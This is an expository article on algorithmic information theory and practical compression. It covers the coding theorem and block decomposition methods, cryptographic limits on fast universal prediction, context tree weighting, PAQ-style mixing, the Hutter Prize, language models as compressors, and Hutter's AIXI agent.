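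The more serious objection concerns the O(1) term in the theorem. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, argues that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the true complexities of such short strings are probably below 20. He concludes that the method is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove its values correct. For example, the 8-bit string 10111011 has an estimated probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a complexity of 21 bits, far more than the string's length.

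*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) accepts that for short strings different machines can give "different values, or even different orders", so the choice of machine can affect the results even if only their ranking matters. It argues that the method avoids this choice by sampling all the machines. Soler-Toscano and colleagues also found that the four-state and five-state results agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

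That agreement shows that the results are stable as the machines get bigger, but not that they are independent of the type of machine, because both runs used the same rules for how a machine moves, halts and produces output. Those rules are also a choice. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, an October 2026 study of the Phaistos disc, ran all 16.8 million three-state machines under its own convention, whereas there are 7.5 million under the 2012 convention.

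### Longer strings

For strings of more than about 12 bits, Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, cut the string into short blocks and look each one up in the table. The block decomposition method then adds the results:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(b) + log₂ (number of times b occurs)],

where the sum runs over the different blocks b and CTM(b) is a block's value from the coding theorem method. It takes very little time once the table exists. It can also detect a block that looks random but comes from a small machine, which an ordinary compressor would miss.

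The formula ignores the order of the blocks, so it fails badly on long data. There are only 4,096 possible 12-bit blocks, with values of up to roughly 36 bits. In a gigabyte of coin flips, each block occurs about 163,000 times, which adds 17 bits for each distinct block. The total is about 27 kilobytes, although almost no such file has a program much shorter than a gigabyte. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that when the method loses accuracy, it behaves like Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs.

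Sakabe and colleagues address another flaw. The method counts the full description length of every different block, even when one is another with its 0s and 1s swapped. Their revised method describes some blocks in full and the rest as modifications of those. Choosing the best blocks to describe in full is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The paper gives a plan for implementing the revised method but no results on data.

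*Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, November 2026) independently compared block decomposition with standard compression methods on 200-bit strings. The study sampled equally from every level of complexity, because nearly all randomly chosen strings are close to the maximum. Block decomposition gave values from about 30 to 577 bits, so the most complex strings scored nearly three times their length. The number of strings at each level also rose and fell in waves, probably because of the cuts between blocks. A version with overlapping blocks removed the waves but introduced an abrupt jump.

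The comparison also bears on the claim that block decomposition finds patterns that compressors miss. It included LZ76, an older method from the family behind ZIP files, which looks for repeats of earlier text. Strings rated simple by block decomposition were generally rated simple by LZ76 too, but LZ76 also gave low values to many strings with high block decomposition values. At this length, then, LZ76 detected most of the patterns that block decomposition found, as well as others that block decomposition missed.

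Block decomposition may still be useful as a statistic, even if it is not close to the length of the shortest program. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025), Sakabe and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights take only two values and reported that it tracked training more closely than entropy did.

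## Could a fast algorithm ever predict nearly as well?

S_Kt predicts nearly as well as M on data from fast sources, but it takes exponentially long to compute. If secure cryptography is possible, no fast algorithm can match its accuracy, even by a method that avoids calculating S_Kt. Some sources would then be fast to run and easy for M to learn, but no fast predictor would do noticeably better on them than a coin flip.

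### An opponent of equal speed

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any computable predictor p can have unlimited regret relative to a second predictor that takes about the same time to run. The second predictor runs p and then gives a probability of, say, 0.99 to the bit to which p gives the lower probability. Putnam's procedure always writes that bit, so the second predictor gives a probability of 0.99 to every bit in the sequence. After a million bits, p has a total log loss of at least a million, while the second predictor's is about 14,500.

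Averaging p and its opponent with equal weights solves the problem on this sequence, since the mixture's regret relative to the opponent is at most 1 bit. But the mixture has its own opponent. Ebtekar and colleagues add that systematically including many such opponents makes the mixture much slower and still leaves it open to unlimited regret.

So no fast predictor is best on every sequence. But each of these sequences is designed to make one particular predictor fail, and another predictor of about the same speed can predict it well. One could object that real data isn't designed this way. Cryptography provides a stronger example, a single source that no fast predictor can predict well.

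### A source that defeats every fast predictor

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer output that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. An efficient test runs in polynomial time and may use random numbers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by requiring that the test's chance of accepting the generator's output and its chance of accepting coin flips differ only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every c, where k is the length of the seed. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this condition exactly when no efficient predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

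Suppose a generator's program is 2,000 bits long and turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The program and the seed together make a 2,128-bit program that prints the whole output, so M's total loss is at most about 2,128 bits, while an efficient predictor's is about a million.

A predictor's probabilities for all the million-bit strings add up to at most 1, so only about one string in 10¹⁵ can have a total loss of 999,950 bits or less. This means a predictor almost never saves 50 bits on coin flips. If a fast predictor saved 50 bits on even 1% of the generator's outputs, checking its total loss would efficiently distinguish the outputs from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

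| Predictor | Total loss on the million bits | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with the right seed built in | 0 | Fast |
| Mixture over all 2¹²⁸ seeds | At most 128 bits | Trillions of years |
| M | At most about 2,128 bits | Uncomputable |
| S_Kt | At most about 2,151 bits | Finite, but longer still |
| Any efficient predictor without the seed | About 1,000,000 bits | Fast |

The predictor in the first row is as fast as the generator, so penalizing slow programs does not remove the gap. If the generator takes ten million steps, S_Kt penalizes it by only 23 bits more than M does. The slow part is finding the seed. Each output bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after 128 bits or so only one or two still fit, and a predictor with unlimited time could then predict the rest. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every seed.

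The mixture over seeds is computable but intractable, so the halting problem plays no part in this. Strictly, the definition describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it does not cover a fixed length of 128 bits. For a real generator, the corresponding claim is that nobody can do much better than trying every seed.

### Prediction and code-breaking

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because multiplication is fast and there is no publicly known fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom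 generator. So if one-way functions exist, no fast predictor can learn every fast source.

In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) also announced the converse, and summarized the result as "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". They start from M_T(x), a version of M that counts only the programs that print x within T steps. If a fraction 2^(−k) of all programs print x within T steps, a random sample of about 2^k programs will probably include one of them. They get a sample of that size by using a random hash function to turn each k-bit string into a full program.

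If one-way functions do not exist, a fast algorithm can run this process backwards and find a k-bit string whose program prints x. The smallest k for which it succeeds is within about 3 of −log₂ M_T(x) for at least two-thirds of the hash functions. A sharper version estimates M_T(x) to within any chosen percentage. Ratios of these estimates then give the predictions, just as ratios of M's values do.

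*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the task in its modern form. An algorithm is given the output of a fast randomized program and must sample random bits that could have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities. Running the program further on those bits gives a possible continuation of the data.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t, a measure of how far a string can be compressed, is "mildly hard on average" to compute. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. (This is different from Levin's Kt, which has no fixed time limit.) "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong with probability at least 1/p(n) on random n-bit strings, once n is large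 enough (*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, 2026). The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1+ε)n steps, where ε is any fixed number above zero.

Liu and Pass use the hardness of compression to construct a one-way function. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of program bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Anyone who could invert this function could find K^t(x) by trying to find a one-bit program that prints x, then a two-bit program, and so on until the inversion succeeds.

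The other direction uses the fact that a generator's outputs have short, fast programs, while coin flips almost never do. An algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string could therefore tell the two apart. An algorithm that is only usually right might fail on exactly the generator's outputs, because they are such a small share of all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are then common enough that the algorithm is correct on some of them.

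The result is surprising because a trivial method already does well. Few strings have programs much shorter than themselves, so an algorithm that answers "n bits" for every n-bit string overestimates by more than about 10 bits for only one string in a thousand. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm with even a slightly better success rate than this kind of guess could break one-way functions.

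The 1990 paper left out most of the proof for prediction. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, worked it out. In their version, a short random program generates a source, which generates the data. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast algorithm predicts well for most data produced this way, although it may still predict poorly for particular sources.

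Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, cover every fast source, but they make the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-limited Kolmogorov complexity on all strings. This would be true if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Under this assumption, a fast predictor would need a number of symbols proportional to s/ε² to come within ε of the true probabilities in, say, 90% of rounds, where s is the length in bits of a program for the source. Even a predictor with unlimited time needs that many, up to a constant factor.

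One-way functions also make the order of the data matter. Without a time limit, describing x and then y takes almost the same number of bits as describing y and then x. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with proving that this symmetry fails for time-limited complexity if one-way functions exist. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that, for programs that may use random bits, the symmetry fails on average exactly when one-way functions exist. A fast predictor can predict the product of two large primes without loss if the primes come first, but if factoring is hard, it can't work out the primes when the product comes first.

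### Do one-way functions exist?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but a proof that P ≠ NP might not be enough to show that they exist. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Nanashima and Hirahara, 2026) describes it as a long-standing open question whether one-way functions must exist if NP problems are hard in typical cases. The main evidence that they exist is that some candidates have survived decades of attempts to break them.

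Some candidates have recently done worse. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but they said the weaknesses do not extend to the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had also announced an algorithm for some of the mathematical puzzles behind post-quantum cryptography. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes that result as theoretical and sees no immediate threat. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the episode has made the ability to switch algorithms a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

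The assumption is only that some one-way function exists, and breaking a cipher rules out just one candidate. Liu and Pass list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as the best-known sources of candidates. A large quantum computer would break the first two, but the assumption could still be true.

Many of the most exposed systems also depend on assumptions beyond the existence of one-way functions. Pimpale (2026) argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption, which lets people who share no secret communicate securely, rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break. One-way functions are enough for pseudorandom generators, digital signatures and encryption with a shared key, but nobody has shown that they are enough for public-key encryption. The million-bit example could still hold even if every public-key system failed.

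Refuting the assumption would require breaking every candidate, including ones nobody has written down. Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is. It treats the first log₂ n or so bits of its input as a small program and runs that program on the rest. If some one-way function exists, its program appears at the start of about one input in n, and Levin's function is hard to invert on those inputs. A fast way to invert Levin's function would therefore rule out one-way functions, and by Impagliazzo and Levin's result it would also make fast universal prediction possible. Breaking a single generator would only make that generator's output predictable.

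### Data that do not look like ciphertext

If one-way functions exist, there are sources that no fast algorithm can predict well, but these need not include rainfall records or novels. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved, without assuming anything about one-way functions, that a fast algorithm can predict a source to a fixed accuracy exactly when short, fast programs can generate its data block by block. Each program may read all the earlier blocks, and the programs' total length must be close to the source's entropy, which is the lowest average code length any method could achieve.

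The generator's output fails this test. If the blocks are 20 bits long, describing each one takes about 20 bits, because restating the seed would require 128 bits and recovering it from earlier blocks would take too long.

For data that pass the test, Hirahara and Nanashima give an explicit prediction method. It runs random programs that can read the earlier blocks, keeps one whose output matches the current block so far, and predicts that program's next bit. Matching 19 bits by chance takes about half a million attempts, so short blocks keep the running time polynomial. The user chooses how fast the time limit grows with the length of the data. If any efficient algorithm can predict a source to a given accuracy, this method can too under some choice of limit, though each choice still has its own Putnam sequence. Hirahara and Nanashima accept that the method may be too slow in practice.

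Real data sets contain some cryptographic material. Finzi and colleagues contrast computer code and animal photographs, which have structure that a learner can extract, with configuration files full of random keys and hashes, which have almost none. The gap between a fast predictor and M is clearest for encrypted text. A fast predictor has a loss of about 8 million bits on a megabyte of it, while M's loss is only the bits needed to specify the original text, the key and the encryption program. The cryptographic argument can't be used to estimate how much of a fast predictor's loss M could avoid on ordinary text or weather records.

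## How do practical compressors average over many models?

A compressor has to finish in a reasonable time, so it uses a much smaller class of models than all computer programs. Context tree weighting, a method from 1995, still computes an exact Bayesian mixture over its class. If it looks back at most ten bits, it averages over more than 10¹⁸¹ models, yet each new bit changes only 11 small records. The compressors that win competitions don't compute an exact mixture. They run many hand-built models and adjust the weight of each as they go. Large language models compress text further, but only if the comparison leaves out the model's size.

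### Context tree weighting

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens designed context tree weighting for sequences of bits. Each model in its class predicts the next bit from the last few, and the number of bits it uses can depend on their values. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that uses only the last bit if that bit is a 1, and the last two bits otherwise. The paper draws this model as a tree with three leaves, one each for sequences ending in 1, 10 and 00. Each leaf holds a probability that the next bit is a 1.

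The method learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones so far, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives

probability that the next bit is 1 = (b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The KT estimator adds ½ to each count instead of the 1 that Laplace's rule adds, so its predictions move away from ½ faster. On a run of a million ones, its total log loss is about 11 bits, compared with 20 for Laplace's rule. On any sequence of n bits, its regret relative to the best fixed probability is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits.

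Nobody knows in advance which tree suits the data, so the method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. It keeps one complete tree of that depth, with counts at every node. The root stands for no context at all, its two children for "the last bit was 0" and "the last bit was 1", and so on down. Let KT(node) be the probability that the KT estimator gives to all the bits that have followed the node's context. The method then works upwards from the deepest nodes, where P(node) is simply KT(node). Everywhere else,

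P(node) = ½ KT(node) + ½ P(child 0) × P(child 1).

The first half of the formula covers the possibility that older bits don't help, so one estimate is enough for this context. The second half covers the possibility that they do help, so it splits the context in two according to the next older bit and applies the same formula to each part. P(root) is the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is the value P(root) would have after adding a 1 to the sequence, divided by its current value.

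With D = 1, there are only two trees. One ignores the context, and the other keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The table shows the probability that each tree gives to each successive bit of the sequence 101010, which is preceded by a 0.

| Bit | No context | Last bit as context | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
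| 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| **Total log loss** | **7.68 bits** | **3.36 bits** | **4.29 bits** |

The recursion gives the mixture's total probability directly. KT(root) is 0.0049 and each child has probability 0.3125, so the total is ½ × 0.0049 + ½ × 0.3125² = 0.0513, or 4.29 bits. This is 0.93 bits more than the better tree's loss, and the difference can't exceed 1 bit because each tree has a prior weight of ½.

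For D = 2, multiplying out the recursion gives five trees. The tree that uses no context has weight 1/2, and the other four have weight 1/8 each. In general, a tree T has weight 2^(−Γ(T)), where Γ(T) is the number of nodes in T, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. Like Solomonoff's prior, this prior favours simple models, but it measures simplicity by tree size rather than program length.

The number of trees grows from 5 at depth 2 to 677 at depth 4 and 458,330 at depth 5. But at depth D, a new bit affects only the D + 1 nodes on one path from the root to a deepest node. Veness and colleagues estimate that summing over the trees one by one would take around 2^(2^D) steps, while the recursion takes a number of steps proportional to D for each new bit, regardless of how many bits came before.

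Adding up the costs of not knowing the tree and of not knowing its probabilities gives a bound on the regret. For any tree T with L leaves, and any fixed probabilities at those leaves,

regret after n bits ≤ Γ(T) + L × (½ log₂(n/L) + 1),

provided that n is at least L. In the example, the best choice of fixed probabilities predicts the alternation without loss. The bound is then 4.6 bits, and the mixture actually lost 4.29. If the alternation went on for a million bits, the bound would be about 22 bits. So for any source whose memory reaches back at most D bits, the regret per bit goes to zero.

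Data often come in units of several bits, such as the eight-bit bytes of a text file, and a tree that looks only at recent bits may not reveal which of the eight comes next. Veness and colleagues keep a separate tree for each position in the unit. The combined probability is the product of the separate ones, so the result is still an exact mixture and still fast. (Because the exact answer is available, researchers have also used context tree weighting to check what neural networks learn.)

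Context tree weighting with maximum depth D misses every pattern that depends on bits more than D places back, and it handles some nearer patterns badly. Suppose each bit is a noisy copy of the bit 20 places earlier. A tree has to split on the most recent bit first and work backwards, so it can capture this pattern only by splitting on all 20 bits. It must then estimate about a million separate probabilities, when two would be enough. Context tree weighting also can't compress the binary digits of π at any practical depth, because they look like random coin flips even though a short program can generate them.

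### Mixing with learned weights

Most file compressors use less of the context than this. *tufazip*, an October 2026 report by Tommy He on a compressor of the same name, includes a short history. The common program gzip replaces a repeated string with a reference to an earlier copy within the last 32 kilobytes, then gives shorter codes to more frequent symbols. Its implicit prediction is therefore little more than that recent strings will recur. Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984, counts which characters have followed the current context before. If the context is new, it falls back to a shorter one.

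PAQ, a family of compressors that Matt Mahoney started, runs many such models at once. According to Mahoney, the models predict the next bit independently, and a neural network combines their predictions. PAQ has specialised models for text, program code and several image formats. Delétang and colleagues note that most of PAQ8's models match contexts, and that these contexts can have gaps, unlike those in PPM. One model could therefore use only the bit 20 places back, and learn the noisy copy from two sets of counts.

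How should a compressor combine them? The weighted average in a Bayesian mixture can never be more confident than its most confident member. Mahoney (2010), in *Data Compression Explained*, covers an alternative called logistic mixing, which adds up log-odds. Each model's probability pᵢ that the next bit is a 1 becomes a score

sᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

which is zero for a probability of 1/2, positive above it and negative below. The mixer computes the weighted sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … and turns the result back into a probability p.

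Suppose two models both predict that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Any Bayesian mixture of them also gives 0.9. In logistic mixing, each model's score is its log-odds, 2.20. If both weights are 1, the scores sum to 4.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.988. This is correct if zeros and ones are equally common and the two models rely on independent evidence. If they rely on the same evidence, weights of ½ each are better, and they give 0.9 again.

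The mixer learns which case applies. After each bit it changes every weight by

η × (bit − p) × sᵢ,

where η is a small learning rate. If η is 0.01 and the bit turns out to be a 0 after the forecast of 0.988, both weights fall by about 0.022. If it is a 1, they rise by less than 0.001. This is gradient descent on the log loss, the method that trains most neural networks, applied here to a network with a single layer. In practice the mixer also keeps several sets of weights and picks one according to the context, so it can rely on different models inside a number and inside a word.

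A Bayesian mixture eventually gives most of its weight to the member that has predicted best overall. Logistic mixing searches for the best combination of models, which may be much better than any single model, and it keeps adjusting when the data change. However, it lacks the simple guarantee that regret relative to a member with prior weight w never exceeds log₂(1/w). It also has no explicit prior. Instead, the programmer uses judgement to choose the models, the starting weights and the learning rate. PAQ would still miss the pattern in a gigabyte of the digits of π unless someone had added a model that computes them.

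cmix, by Byron Knoll, carries the approach further. It takes over models from PAQ8 and other programs and adds a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one symbol to the next and also trains during compression.

### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter has offered money for better text compression since 2006, arguing that compressing human knowledge well requires something close to intelligence. The test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. According to the rule quoted in Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded for Even Smaller Data Compression Milestone*, an entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, and the combined size of the compressor and the archive must be smaller than the record. Because the compressor's size counts, an entrant gains nothing by storing Wikipedia's text inside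 it.

According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, a program may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and run for at most about 50 hours, and it must improve on the record by at least 1%. Each percent of improvement earns about €5,000. As of April 2026, the record was 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it with the program fx2-cmix and received €7,950 in October 2024.

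Progress has been slow. The record is 5% below the best result of 2019. On the smaller file that the contest used before 2020, four winners in eleven years reduced the total by 17%. Every record is an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity, for a reference machine that runs such programs, but no one can tell how far the complexity is below that bound.

The entries have also become more specialised. The changes that won *fx2-cmix* the latest award include, according to its notes, language processing, a transformation designed for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. Models that learn as they go benefit when similar articles are next to each other, and the decompressor can restore the original order. *cmix-obias*, a later submission built partly on fx2-cmix, made its program 76% faster and used the time saved for a recurrent network with 256 cells. It also includes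 a network trained in advance, whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

Fraser (2026), in the January talk *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether a system that scores better is really more "intelligent". Fraser thinks recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9, though PAQ8 apparently was not. The size rule penalizes such tuning, because every fact about the file that a programmer builds in makes the program longer. A built-in fact that adds 100 bytes to the program and saves a kilobyte in the compressed data still improves the description of enwik9, but it may not help with any other file.

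Mahoney's *Generic Compression Benchmark* tests compressors on a million bit strings printed by random Turing machines with a time limit, which is close to sampling from a speed prior. Newly generated files give almost the same scores, so an entrant gains nothing by tuning a program to one file. But a program that compresses this data well may not do as well on text, whose regularities come from people rather than random programs.

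### Language models as compressors

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested whether a network trained on text could compress other kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained on websites, books, computer code and Wikipedia. The test sets were a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They kept the model's weights fixed, cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces, passed the bytes to the model as if they were text, and computed code lengths from its probabilities.

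The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio, and LZMA2 is the compression method 7-Zip uses. The small transformer had 3.2 million parameters and had trained only on the first tenth of enwik9.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, weights included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
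| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small transformer | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

A model trained on text thus beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) It did this through in-context learning. It compressed better the further it read into a piece, because it picked up regularities such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

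The last column reverses the result. A decoder needs the same model as the encoder, and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. With the weights included, the compressed Wikipedia file is 140 times as large as the original. Chinchilla saves about 99 megabytes per gigabyte of speech compared with FLAC, so it would need about 1.4 terabytes of speech to make up for its size. For any amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which the extra weights add more bytes than they save. The small transformer is well suited to a gigabyte of text, because its weights add only 6 megabytes and it beats LZMA2 even when they are counted.

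Whether to count the model's weights in the compressed size depends on the purpose. If the goal is to measure how briefly one file can be described, the weights belong in the total, as they do in Solomonoff's theory. If a million people already have the model and want to send each other files, its size hardly matters. But leaving out the weights can make compression look better than it is, because the model may have seen the test data in training. Chinchilla's training set included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% could partly reflect memorization. The image and speech results are better evidence, since Delétang and colleagues think the training text is unlikely to have included such data.

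A frozen language model has no list of hypotheses to average over. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a May 2026 review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, argues that the training data set both the hypothesis class and the prior. On this view, the model behaves roughly like a mixture over the kinds of source in its training data, weighted by how common they were. In the 2023 test, the model also missed any links between pieces of text, because it started afresh every 2,048 bytes. When Delétang and colleagues cut the text into the same pieces for gzip, its compressed size rose from 32.3% to 48.1% of the original.

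### Later tests

If the training data act as a prior, a frozen model should do badly on kinds of data that were rare in training. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (2026) found this when it tested LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the eight most widely spoken languages. Traditional compressors beat the model by a considerable margin. Relative to the best of them, it did more than three times worse on the other languages than on English. In the worst case, it compressed unstructured English data less than half as effectively as ordinary English prose, while the traditional methods did about equally well on everything.

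The audio result from 2023 has not held up well either. It used 8-bit sound, which is too coarse for most listeners. CDs use 16 bits per sample, and studios often use 24. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) ran a similar test in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, using another frozen text model, Llama-2-7B, on music, speech, birdsong and sound effects. FLAC compressed every dataset better than Llama-2-7B did, except one set of 8-bit speech. On the 16-bit version of the speech recordings from the 2023 test, FLAC shrank the data by a factor of 1.74 and Llama-2-7B by 1.64.

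Transformers do better once they train on audio. A model that treats each sample as one symbol must assign probabilities to 65,536 possible values at 16 bits and 16.8 million at 24 bits. Long and colleagues split each sample into bytes, so their transformer predicts one of 256 values at a time. With 90 million parameters, it compressed the 16-bit speech by a factor of 2.11 and beat FLAC on all the 16-bit datasets. On 24-bit music it reached only 1.48, compared with FLAC's 1.63. Long and colleagues suggest that the last bits of such recordings are mostly inaudible noise, which FLAC's simple code may already handle almost perfectly. If so, a better predictor would gain little, whatever class of models it averages over. These factors exclude the transformer's weights, which take up about 180 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

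Much smaller networks, trained on raw bytes from several kinds of data, add less to the compressed size. Long and colleagues credit David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues with showing that small pretrained transformers can compete with FLAC on 8-bit audio. A network of ten million parameters takes up 20 megabytes, or 2% of a gigabyte, so it can save more space than it takes up on a single large file. Its prior again comes from its training data, so it can compress unfamiliar kinds of data poorly, as the small transformer did in the 2023 test.

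On English text, frozen models have kept improving. Tacconelli (2026) presents Nacrith, a compressor built around a small language model, which shrinks the first 100 million bytes of enwik9 to 11.7 million. The last winner of the old Hutter Prize, in 2017, compressed the same text to 15.3 million bytes. But that figure includes the decompressor, while Nacrith's excludes the model's weights, which take up about 500 megabytes, five times the size of the file. Memorised Wikipedia articles can't explain all of Nacrith's success, since it compressed a document published after the model's training ended to 0.72 bits per byte, compared with 0.94 for the enwik9 text.

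### Leaving the weights out of the archive

A decoder doesn't need to receive the weights if it can compute them itself. The encoder can predict a stretch of text, encode it, and only then train on it. Once the decoder has recovered that stretch, it can do exactly the same training, so both sides continue with identical networks. The archive then has to contain only the encoded text, the program and whatever is needed to initialize the network.

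tufazip compresses enwik9 in this way. It starts from a model with 34 million parameters, trained in advance and squeezed into 4.33 megabytes. Two of that model's layers are copied to make a network with twelve layers and 163 million parameters, and all twelve go on learning separately as the file passes through. At two bytes per parameter the finished network would take up 326 megabytes, about three times as much as the whole entry. The total, with starting weights and decoder, is 105,388,353 bytes.

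That is 5% below the Hutter Prize record, but tufazip could not win the prize. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that it needs two Nvidia B200 processors and takes about a week to compress the file and about another week to decompress it. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) ranks programs by the same kind of total, but without the prize's time limits. Tufazip took second place there when Tommy He submitted it in September 2026.

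tufazip has no explicit mixture. At each moment it holds a single network, and the class it searches consists of whatever that network can represent and gradient descent can reach before the file ends. The starting weights act as its prior, and they have to save more than the 4.33 megabytes they cost. By late November, according to Downing, a dozen compressors could beat its score, all of them hybrids that combine a neural network with other methods. So hand-built models apparently still catch regularities in Wikipedia that a transformer of this size misses or learns too late. A context model can make use of a phrase after seeing it once, while gradient descent usually needs several examples.

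## What became of the attempt to build an agent on the same principle?

Unlike a compressor, an agent has to act as well as predict, and its actions affect what it sees next. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's mixture to agents in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Hutter's agent, AIXI, is uncomputable. The computable version with the strongest guarantee is far too slow to run, and the versions that do run have mastered only small games.

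### AIXI

The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action a and receives a response x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle m. In cycle t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{xₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{xₘ} [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q that prints the responses x₁ … xₘ when it is given the actions a₁ … aₘ. This sum is Solomonoff's mixture, except that each program is now a possible environment that reads the agent's actions. The rest of the formula is planning. AIXI averages over the possible responses, and at each later step it assumes that it will take the best action given what it has seen by then.

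Planning ahead makes the agent explore. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example with two options, each with a fixed loss that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the agent tries the first option and finds that its loss is 2. The second has an expected loss of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next step will never try it. But the second option has a one in four chance of a loss of 1, which would save one unit in every later round. Trying it adds half a unit of loss on average and saves an average of a quarter of a unit per later round, so it is worthwhile if at least three more rounds follow.

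No agent collects more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it is weaker than Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a prior that gives so much weight to environments where any change of behaviour is catastrophic that the agent never changes its behaviour, and so never finds out that the belief is false. Because the prior depends on the reference machine, a bad choice of machine can permanently harm the agent's performance.

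*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a related theorem from 2011. For any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, there is an environment where its expected reward may never settle within 0.24 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### AIXItl

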